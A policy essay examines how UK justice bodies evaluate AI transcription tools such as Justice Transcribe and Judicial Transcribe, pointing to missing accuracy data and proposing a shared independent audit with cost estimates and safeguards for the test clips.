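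The minister Sarah Sackman told Parliament in January that tribunal tests in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber had "evidenced strong accuracy" (Sackman, 2026, *Criminal Proceedings*). That phrase doesn't show how well the software handles a mumbled answer. The Ministry of Justice has since introduced a tool called Judicial Transcribe throughout the chamber, where it produces case notes and hearing records, according to the ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer*.

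The Hertfordshire evaluation went further in one respect, because Paul Walley and Helen Glasspoole-Bird compared the software's work with that of people. The software drafted witness statements from video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports hallucinations and lower readability. Those results concern the first version of the application, and readability is separate from accuracy, since a false statement can be easy to read.

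Justice Transcribe is by far the most widely used of these systems. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) counts over 1.2 million meetings between October 2025 and late July 2026. It assumes that each meeting saved 10 minutes, for a total of 200,000 hours. The ministry calls this figure an illustration and says it does not account for summary quality. The release contains no error rate, omission count or breakdown by accent, and the quality checks it describes concern how staff counted the meetings.

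By mid-September the total had passed 1.5 million meetings, and the ministry's record under the government's standard for algorithmic transparency was still "in progress". If one meeting in 1,000 produced a serious error, the records of people under supervision would contain 1,500 such errors. The true rate could be higher or lower. The ministry is also testing a version of the tool in courts for interviews that inform pre-sentence reports, which judges read before sentencing.

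Early pilots measured staff opinion. *Reducing administrative burden for justice professionals with AI transcription*, a government page, reports a 75% reduction in note-taking time and a satisfaction score of 4.5 out of 5. It also mentions "enhanced accuracy" but lists no accuracy result. Scottish Legal News reports that probation officers told the National Audit Office their records had improved. They may well be right, because rushed notes also leave things out. But an officer who reads a fluent summary without replaying the meeting can't easily notice what is missing.

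These results cannot be ranked. The Society of Evidence Based Policing's *Beyond Responsible AI* argues that police have evaluations of AI, but that these use different methods and measure the same outcomes in different ways. If every public body used the same definitions to report unmarked guesses and silent omissions, buyers could at least compare products on the faults that matter most for evidence.

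### Cost and trade secrets

The largest cost of an audit is careful listening. Suppose three people each transcribe ten hours of ordinary interviews, which takes four to ten times the length of the audio, and one hour of indistinct recordings, which takes 60 to 100 times. That is 300–600 hours of work, or £15,000–30,000 at an assumed £50 an hour. The scripted recordings and the analysis would cost extra. One small force might struggle to pay, but the 43 territorial forces in England and Wales could share the transcription cost for less than £700 each and add tests of local accents and equipment separately.

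Most of the audit needs neither the program's code nor its training data, which should ease any concern a supplier has about exposing trade secrets. The auditor submits recordings and examines the output, and can check whether confidence scores match accuracy without knowing how the software calculates them. The supplier does have to identify the software version, provide the software's alternative transcriptions and let the auditor publish the results.

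The auditor also has to keep the test clips secret, because a supplier that trains its software on them will get later scores that are too good. The contract should forbid such training, and the auditor should replace some clips every year. The defence still needs to examine the clips, and a court could allow that on condition that the defence's expert keeps them confidential.

The new national centre for police AI could run a shared audit, since it will offer forces technical assurance, but a university or the Forensic Science Regulator would be more credible in selecting the clips and publishing the failures. The centre also has the job of getting AI into every force, and it would be judging products it had helped to develop. If a supplier refuses independent testing, a force can still use its product to find passages in a recording, provided someone listens to each passage before relying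 on it.
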